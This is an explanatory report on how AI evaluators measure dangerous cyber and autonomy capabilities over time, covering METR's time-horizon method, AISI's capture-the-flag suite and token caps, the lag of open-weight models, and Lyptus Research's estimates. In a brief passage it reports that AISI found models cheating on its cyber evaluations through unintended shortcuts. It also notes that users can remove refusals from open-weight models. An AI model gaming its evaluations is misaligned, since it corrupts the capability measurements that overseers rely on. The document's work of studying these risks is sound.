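# Task suites that measure dangerous AI capabilities over time, and what short tasks miss about whole operations

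## How tasks of known length are turned into a capability trend

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do serious harm, either on its own or when someone uses it. Evaluators focus most on attacks on computer systems, chemical and biological weapons, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto machines outside its developer's control. They assemble sets of tasks in these fields, called task suites, and give the same suite to successive models. Many developers of the most advanced models have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

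Many suites also label each task with the time a skilled person would need to do it. Evaluators can use these labels to express a model's ability in minutes or hours and plot its growth across model generations. The tasks are mostly short and contained. It is much harder to tell whether a model that succeeds on them could carry out a full operation, meaning everything a real actor must do from first preparation to the harmful result, including coping with defenders and failures.

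### Substitutes for the real operation

Evaluators cannot just have a model carry out a full operation and measure the result. Letting a model attack a working company's network would be a crime and would harm people, and testing a model's instructions for making a dangerous pathogen by following them would produce the pathogen. Even a government with the legal authority to run such a test would learn little from it, because a real operation may last weeks, happens once, and depends on luck and the defenders' alertness as well as on the model. Measuring a trend requires many attempts under equal conditions, repeated for every new model. Publishing the tests is also dangerous, because a faithful enough test of a weapon-making step is close to a recipe for it.

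So evaluators use substitutes, which can be roughly ranked by how much of the work they cover. Multiple-choice or short-answer question sets cover the least. They test what a model knows and cost almost nothing to run. Narrow tasks come next. They are self-contained and test one or a few skills in isolation. In cyber work, the usual narrow task is capture-the-flag, in which a model has to recover a hidden piece of text from a target system, so a program can check the answer without human judgement. Long-form tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls them, are written tasks, such as a full laboratory protocol, that graders mark against a rubric. They cover more of the work, but only on paper.

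A cyber range is a more realistic test, in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network. Its designers normally build in a planted path, a deliberate route to the goal, so they know the exercise is possible. An uplift study tests the model's users instead of the model, by comparing people who have AI help with people who do not. Tests at any level of realism may use a proxy task, a safer or simpler substitute for the dangerous one, such as working with a harmless organism instead of a pathogen. A question set can hold thousands of items but a range study only a handful of networks, so the most realistic tests tend to have the smallest samples.

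A fairly small group of organisations builds these task suites. AISI is part of the British government, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that focuses on what models can do without supervision. Security firms build cyber tasks and ranges, and the AI laboratories run their own tests before they release a model. The laboratories have the best access to the models but also a stake in the results. Outside evaluators have no such stake, though they often depend on the laboratories for access. The groups also share tools. For example, when METR (2026) revised its suite in January 2026, it moved its testing from in-house software to Inspect, an open-source framework that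 AISI developed.

### Timing people, then testing models

The best-known method for turning such tests into a trend comes from METR, which first published it in March 2025. Test suites become saturated when models solve nearly all of the tasks, so the suite no longer measures differences between models. This is happening faster and faster, and a percentage on one suite has no clear relation to a percentage on its successor. Kwa and colleagues therefore proposed a common scale called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

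The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each, and SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds. METR wrote the SWAA tasks so that the suite could measure models as weak as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One task that takes people three seconds is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

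METR then had professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same environment as the models, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. METR used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to set a human baseline for 148 tasks, meaning a measured time or score of human experts on the same task. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 more. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average taken on logarithms, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. On RE-Bench, everyone instead gets eight hours, and the average human score after that time becomes the pass mark.

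Because only successful human attempts are counted, and often fewer than half succeeded on the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues expect the recorded lengths of those tasks to be too short. Such choices affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler's (2026) re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, while no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

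Each model then attempts the tasks using a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A token budget limits how much text the model can read and write in one attempt. In the original study, each model attempted each task about eight times; METR's current procedure uses six attempts. A program scores each attempt, and a threshold converts continuous scores to pass or fail.

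### The formula, and a worked example

What remains is to find, for each model, the curve that best describes how success falls as tasks grow longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of human time, and gives less weight to tasks that come from large families of similar ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and b are parameters fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the difference of logarithms is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls around h as tasks get longer. A model with a large b completes nearly all tasks shorter than h and almost none that are longer, while a model with a small b fails a fair number of short tasks and still completes some very long ones.

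The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. Setting P to 0.8 makes the exponential term equal to 1/4, so that b(ln h − ln t) = ln 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is about 10.7, so b = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between roughly 0.8 and 1. The curve for Opus 4.5 was therefore unusually flat, and it implies about a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 22% on a forty-hour task.

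The fitted curve has only two free parameters per model, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. The 27-minute figure is therefore not separate evidence that the model could complete longer tasks but had become no more reliable. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that better results on very long tasks can *lower* the 80% horizon. The same curve also gives Opus 4.5 an absurd 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

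The 289-minute estimate is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, mostly because the suite had so few long tasks. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimate rose to 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31. Two months later, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 20% according to METR (2026).

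The formula treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates the relation from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks of two minutes. Outside that range, the assumption held up fairly well. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies within the range where difficulty barely changes, so a small change in success rate can greatly change the estimated horizon.

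### From horizons to a doubling time

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which means the horizon itself grows exponentially. The slope gives the time it takes the best models' horizon to double. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, a difference of nearly twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240. For 80% horizons, it was 204 days.

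A doubling time of d months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/d) in a year. Small differences in d matter more than they appear to:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's earlier estimate for narrow cyber tasks | about 2.8 times |
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, models of 2019–2025 | about 3.4 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI's later estimate for narrow cyber tasks | about 5.9 times |
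| 131 days | METR's enlarged suite, models since 2023 | about 6.9 times |
| 89 days | METR's enlarged suite, models since 2024 | about 17 times |

The choice of tasks and starting year explains a good part of the spread in doubling times. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the enlarged one, largely because time-horizon estimates fell for old models and rose for newer ones. A press account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but the paper's main result was seven months.

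The slope of the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, all the models' horizons rise together and the slope stays roughly the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues can be unsure of any one horizon and fairly confident of the trend. Similarly, if real operations were ten times harder than the suite at every date, so that each horizon shrank by a factor of ten, the trend would reach any given level only 3.3 doublings later. That is a little under two years if horizons double every seven months, and about 16 months if they double every 4.7 months. But this holds only if the difference is a constant factor. It fails if operations require an ability that the suite doesn't test and that improves at a different rate, or hardly at all. And anyone who must decide about a particular model this month needs that model's horizon, which is less certain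 than the trend.

The longest time horizons have become hard to measure. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its running table of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks far longer than the old ones and others that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

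### What a horizon of some hours does not mean

The hours in a five-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could share them out. In what METR considers a long task, later steps depend on what was learned in earlier ones. The decisive parts of an attack or a laboratory project are often of this kind.

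The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a great deal. METR looked at how GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone planning an operation, because the model may always fail at one indispensable step.

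METR timed skilled people who were new to each task. On a handful of real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the staff's. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to ten or twenty minutes of work for someone who already knows the software. It is not obvious how this applies to attackers, since some know their target intimately and others start without that knowledge.

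A time horizon applies only to the kinds of tasks in the suite used to measure it. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so their horizon cannot be applied to work in a wet laboratory. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed widely. METR puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

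Software work outside a suite also gives lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put the 50% horizon on this work at around two or three hours, in the same year that METR's suite could no longer measure the strongest models. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the models differ and OpenAI estimated both the successes and the human hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of production code.

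Kwa and colleagues tried to measure part of this difference directly. They scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as scarce resources, irreversible mistakes and surroundings that change by themselves. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each extra feature was associated with a drop of about eight percentage points in success, after accounting for the task's length. Models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. This is the best evidence so far that the trend is not an artefact of tidy tests, although even the messier tasks were still fairly tidy.

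A model's chance of completing a full operation depends heavily on whether it can correct its mistakes. Suppose an operation has ten steps, each as difficult for Claude Opus 4.5 as a 27-minute task, and no step allows a second try. If the model has an 80% chance of success at each step and failures are independent, it completes all ten about 11% of the time. The fitted curve puts its chance of success on a single 270-minute task at 51%. One likely reason for the difference is that very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, so a model can notice an error, go back and try something else. An attacker who can retry unnoticed is in a similar position, but if a defender sees the failed step and blocks access, 11% is the better guide. No task in the original suite included an opponent who could do that.

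## The UK AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tasks

AISI uses METR's method to measure AI models' progress at cyberattacks. It has tested models' cyber skills since 2023 and has made the tests harder as the models improved, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It mainly uses a suite of capture-the-flag tasks. The suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026, and two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped AISI build the advanced ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

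To reach the hidden text, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in the target system. Some tasks test reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Others test web exploitation, cryptography or finding flaws in software. AISI keeps the details of its riskier tasks secret, so outsiders mainly know the suite's structure and scores.

### Years of experience and hours of work

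AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines the levels. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) counts the tasks at each level in a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons with older models.

| Level | Experience needed | People AISI has in mind | Tasks in the subset |
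|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical training, little or no security knowledge | Data analysts, engineers | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | Ransomware developers, security analysts | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | Veterans with deep knowledge of attack and defence | 8 |

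The third column is about knowledge. A model that passes the apprentice tasks has roughly the knowledge of an opportunistic criminal. But the criminal also has to pick victims, stay unnoticed and get paid, and no task in the suite covers those steps.

Each task also has a length in expert working time, which AISI needs to calculate time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. METR timed experts on a far larger share of its tasks. AISI's estimates may be too high or too low, and the evidence is weakest for the long tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has only a few measured times for them.

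AISI tests every model with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task. Like METR, it then fits a curve of success against task length and uses the curve to find the 80% horizon. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was 16 minutes. AISI limits this result to its setup, its token cap, and tasks similar to those in the suite.

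The scaffold, the software around a model, also makes a considerable difference. In an experiment for the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, and the model's success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it needed with an unoptimised one. An attacker who puts similar effort into the scaffold can therefore expect better results than AISI's standard test shows.

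### From apprentice tasks to the end of the scale

In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By the time of the Trends Report they solved 50% on average, and during 2025 AISI tested the first model that could solve at least one expert-level task. The best models' time horizon, meaning the length of task they completed half the time, rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI summarised this as a doubling time of roughly eight months.

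AISI called the eight-month estimate an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. One possible reason is that AISI plotted each model at its first release date but tested later versions of some pre-2025 models. This makes those models look more capable than they were at release, and so makes growth look slower.

In February 2026 AISI estimated a much shorter doubling time, 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. The Trends Report's trend line begins in early 2023 and relies entirely on experts' estimates of task length. The February line begins in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The drop from 8 to 4.7 months is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up over that winter. More likely, growth has been faster since late 2024, and the first line averaged the slower and faster periods.

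The 4.7-month doubling time is fairly robust to the choice of models. When AISI left out one model at a time and refitted the line, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. METR uses different tasks and a slightly different selection of models, so the agreement makes it less likely that the pace is specific to AISI's suite. But both organisations use the same basic method, so any fault in it would affect both results.

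AISI published the February estimate in May, by which time two new models had far exceeded it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, solved five of them on every attempt under that cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

How badly did the trend fail as a forecast? Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the calculation for a 12-hour horizon is short:

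720 minutes / 16 minutes = 45

log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 doublings

5.5 × 4.7 months ≈ 26 months

If Sonnet 4.5 had been exactly on the trend, models should have reached 12 hours around November 2027. Instead, they were solving the suite's longest tasks about six months after Sonnet 4.5's release.

The forecast was too slow, but by much less than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, AISI describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier, meaning that other models of the time were better at these tasks. If the best model's horizon was 64 minutes, four times Sonnet 4.5's, reaching 12 hours required only 3.5 more doublings, or about 16 months. Second, a model can solve every 12-hour task and still have an 80% horizon far below 12 hours, because the curve is also fitted to its failures on shorter tasks. AISI's later estimate for the best models, at the same token limit, was only about two hours.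 Going from 16 minutes to two hours takes 2.9 doublings, or about 14 months on the trend, and the models took at most nine months. This comparison is rough because AISI had changed its statistical procedure in the meantime.

Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and AISI says it is unclear whether their results are an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. The models came from competing companies within weeks of each other. According to The Decoder, AISI took this as a sign that the cyber results were a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, the next models from either company should do at least as well.

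The two models still fail some tasks in the suite. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest set of tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview at expert level. The 70-task subset has eight expert tasks and the full suite has at most 26 more, so one task is worth about three percentage points, roughly the difference between the two models.

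Both models fail the hardest tasks more than a quarter of the time, but they almost never fail the six tasks that take people longest. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take an expert 12 hours. An expert may spend much of that time on methodical work that a model does quickly, while a task that takes an expert two hours may depend on an insight that the model fails to produce. The suite is therefore saturated as a measure of task length, but its hardest tasks can still distinguish between models.

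A model may also succeed at a task without having the skill that the task was written to test. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the hidden text by an unintended shortcut, its measured horizon rises unless the evaluators notice and discount the attempt.

### Why AISI caps the tokens

AISI acknowledges that its cap of 2.5 million tokens is low, and it allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. It keeps the low cap on the narrow suite for two reasons. Models from 2024 and 2026 should have the same allowance so that the difference between their results can count as progress, and the method works only if models fail some tasks.

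If a model solves nearly every task regardless of length, its success rate never falls to 80% within the suite, and the fitted curve could place the horizon almost anywhere beyond the longest task. In May AISI reported that, without the cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. The cap makes models fail often enough for AISI to measure a horizon, but the measured horizon is too low.

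Two months later, AISI found a partial workaround. *More compute, more capability*, from early July 2026, estimates horizons at several budgets of up to 50 million tokens. It counts an attempt as a success at a given budget only if the model solved the task within that budget. It also adds a penalty to the fit, a standard way to keep such curves from reaching extreme values. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% horizon from roughly two hours to roughly 14.

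AISI's latest published horizon for this suite, 14 hours, calls for some caution because it is longer than the longest task and so depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data. The models were also still limited to 50 million tokens. Even so, raising the token budget twentyfold lengthened the same models' horizon sevenfold, or nearly three doublings. At the trend rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, that much progress would take more than a year.

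The cap also lowers the measured speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. The same cap therefore hides more of what the newest models can do.

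In AISI's data and METR's, a model uses roughly five to ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long, even counting only the successful attempt that used the fewest. An hour-long task typically takes millions of tokens, so a fixed token cap tends to run out on the longest tasks first. But the relation is loose and can shift as models improve. For example, Mythos Preview needed no more than 2.5 million tokens for tasks of eight to 12 hours.

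AISI planned regular editions of its Trends Report, but the list of posts on its website, which runs to 26 October 2026, includes neither a second edition nor a newer time horizon for the narrow suite. AISI has instead been working on harder tests, including some with active defences.

### What larger budgets buy

AISI had known about the effect of the cap since a joint study with Irregular, which it described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. Each organisation ran older and newer models on a subset of its own private tasks, with far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. Both also gave the models a way to condense the record of their earlier work, since a long attempt produces more text than a model can take in at once.

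Until about November 2025, evaluators had good reason to keep token budgets small. Most models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens cost money and changed little. More recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

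AISI found that success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings, at about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

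A single attack costs little. At the 50-million limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 to nearly $100. The costs add up for evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks several times for every model, but an attacker who wants one particular result doesn't need all those runs. The 2.5-million cap therefore makes testing more practical and is not an estimate of what an attacker could afford.

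Irregular proposed a more useful figure for judging what an attack would cost: the cost per success, or the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the token budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. Evaluators can look for the budget at which it is lowest.

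The study's samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and AISI could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with a larger analysis of ten models on 71 of AISI's narrow tasks, with five attempts at each task and the same 50-million-token limit. All ten models were still improving over the last doubling of the budget, so even 50 million tokens did not show the most they could do.

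McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded on at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky success did not count. Newer models had more tasks within reach, and they solved those tasks more reliably and with fewer tokens. The gains in reach and reliability were concentrated on the harder tasks.

Not every test needs an enormous budget. METR (2026) notes that a single score is good enough when more spending barely changes it, but the measure has to account for spending when the returns are high. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, found almost no benefit from extra tokens on a set of difficult medical questions. They also see a use for results at both high and low budgets, since the former show what a well-funded group could achieve and the latter show what people with little money could.

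There is also reason to doubt that larger budgets would help as much in a real attack. AISI observes that gains seem strongest where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, and may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. Capture-the-flag tasks give very clear feedback, because the goal is to find a piece of hidden text, and in these experiments the model was told whether it had found it. A real intruder often can't tell whether an attempt failed, and a defender may notice repeated attempts.

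### How far open-weight models lag

Governments also use these tasks to compare models. This is particularly useful for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. On release, their developers give up most of the control that developers of closed models keep, such as the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also often remove the refusals an open-weight model was trained to give. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

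In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. To measure the gap, AISI gives an open-weight model the narrow tasks, finds the closed model with the most similar results, and compares their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used all 96 tasks then in the suite, the closed models matched to each open-weight model stayed the same.

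The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, a cyber range in which AISI simulates a corporate network. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, although it had matched the stronger Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks. This is direct evidence that suggests models with equal scores on narrow tasks can perform very differently in longer operations. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has so few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular cyber skill or the ability to plan and keep going over a long attack.

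GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, however, are cheaper to run than the Opus models. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so a user could run the DeepSeek model about 45 times for the same money. AISI compares models at equal numbers of tokens, so its comparisons don't reflect this price advantage.

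AISI warns against applying the gap to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Doing so would predict an equally capable open-weight model between August and November 2026, four to seven months after April. AISI measured the gap against models released up to February, and the result does not show that open-weight developers can repeat the jump that came in April.

The next candidate was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. AISI assessed it jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI, which published the findings a week later, before the weights were public (CAISI, 2026). The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a selection of tests, and they reported no results from AISI's narrow suite. They relied mainly on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's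 script engine and scores it on the milestones it reaches toward a working attack.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3 did not reach the last and most serious milestone, full control of the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. Much of Kimi K3's score came from partial progress, which may be of little use to an attacker who needs full control.

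CAISI also places models on a common scale using a method inspired by item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. A model 400 points higher on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If one model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of one to four), a model 400 points stronger solves it about 71% of the time (odds of ten to four). Kimi K3's position has a wider margin of error than the other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

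On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. But in one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack, on a network with no active defenders. It had failed at the last milestone of each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, so taking over the network presumably didn't require the skill those tasks demand. Narrow tests can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do in a longer attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro's good results overstated how far it would get, and someone who knew only Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench might have ruled out an attack it could complete.

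The comparison with American models covers capability but not what the public can use. CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, but the versions on sale have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so other companies and individuals can run the model on their own machines.

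## Lyptus Research's cyber time horizon and what makes such a number move

Unlike AISI, Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, built its cyber time horizon from public benchmarks and released its data. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, Lyptus found that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across leading models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two strongest models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (3.1 hours) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (3.2 hours), came out in February 2026 and lie above both trend lines.

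Lyptus grew out of a hobby project. In mid-2025 Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer, tested models on five cyber benchmarks at his own expense and found that the best of them solved six-minute tasks half the time. He published this in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) as a rough note, written mainly to learn. The Lyptus figure is about thirty times longer, though the best models in the two studies are ten months apart. At one doubling every 5.7 months, ten months of progress explains a factor of 3.4, which leaves a factor of about nine. Some of that may be real progress, since the newest models are ahead of the trend, but much of it must come from differences in how the two studies were done.

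### Seven public benchmarks on one scale

Lyptus took 291 tasks from seven benchmarks. Five of these had been in Peters's first study, where all the long tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles from competitions. Peters (2025), in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, called that a narrow slice of real offensive work and planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real flaws in real software. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the Lyptus study, lists the human times:

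| Benchmark | Kind of task | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Short terminal commands | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Turning plain English into a command | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Capture-the-flag for school students | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF | Capture-the-flag for university students | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag from professional contests | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
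| CVE-Bench | Reproducing known flaws in real applications | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known memory flaws in real programs | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

The very short tasks are meant to measure old models such as GPT-2. In his first study, Peters simply entered zeros for these models on every capture-the-flag task.

Lyptus calibrated the human times with ten offensive-security professionals. The cyber study cost about $70,000, of which about $10,000 went to the experts, according to Peters on Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the page for a grant that helped pay for the work. At $100 an hour, that would buy 100 hours of the experts' time, a small fraction of the hours behind METR's human baselines. Most of Lyptus's longer times are therefore probably estimates, informed by a smaller number of timed attempts. Joel Becker, a METR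 researcher who co-wrote its time-horizon paper, funded the grant. Lyptus has its own team and tasks but, like AISI, relies on METR's method.

### The human clock

Evaluators set a task's length by timing people who do it, and some people are much faster than others. Peters had real times for only one of his five benchmarks, CyBench. Its tasks came from contests that had recorded when the first team solved each task, known as "first blood", and he kept most of these times unchanged. He then estimated times for the two other sets of contest tasks with help from Claude Opus 4, using CyBench tasks as reference points.

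The first team to finish is faster than a typical expert, and its members may have shared the work. If the winners needed 20 minutes for a task that takes an ordinary professional two hours, a model that solves such tasks half the time gets a horizon of 20 minutes rather than two hours. When a reader raised this problem, Peters agreed that it could explain much of the difference between his six-minute horizon and the horizon of about an hour that METR had found for software.

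Contest clocks can also overstate how long a task takes, because they keep running while a team works on something else. The hardest CyBench task in Peters's first study had a first-blood time of 25 hours. The longest CyBench time listed for the Lyptus study is 6.3 hours, so Lyptus either left that task out or gave it a far shorter time.

Palisade Research, another AI safety group, had times from many more people. In March 2025 it ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, an annual contest run by the security-training company Hack The Box. Of the 8,129 human teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one of the 62 challenges. The best AI entry solved 20 and finished in 859th place. Hack The Box times participants from when they first open a challenge to when they submit the hidden text. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) uses these times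 to put the 50% horizon at about one hour.

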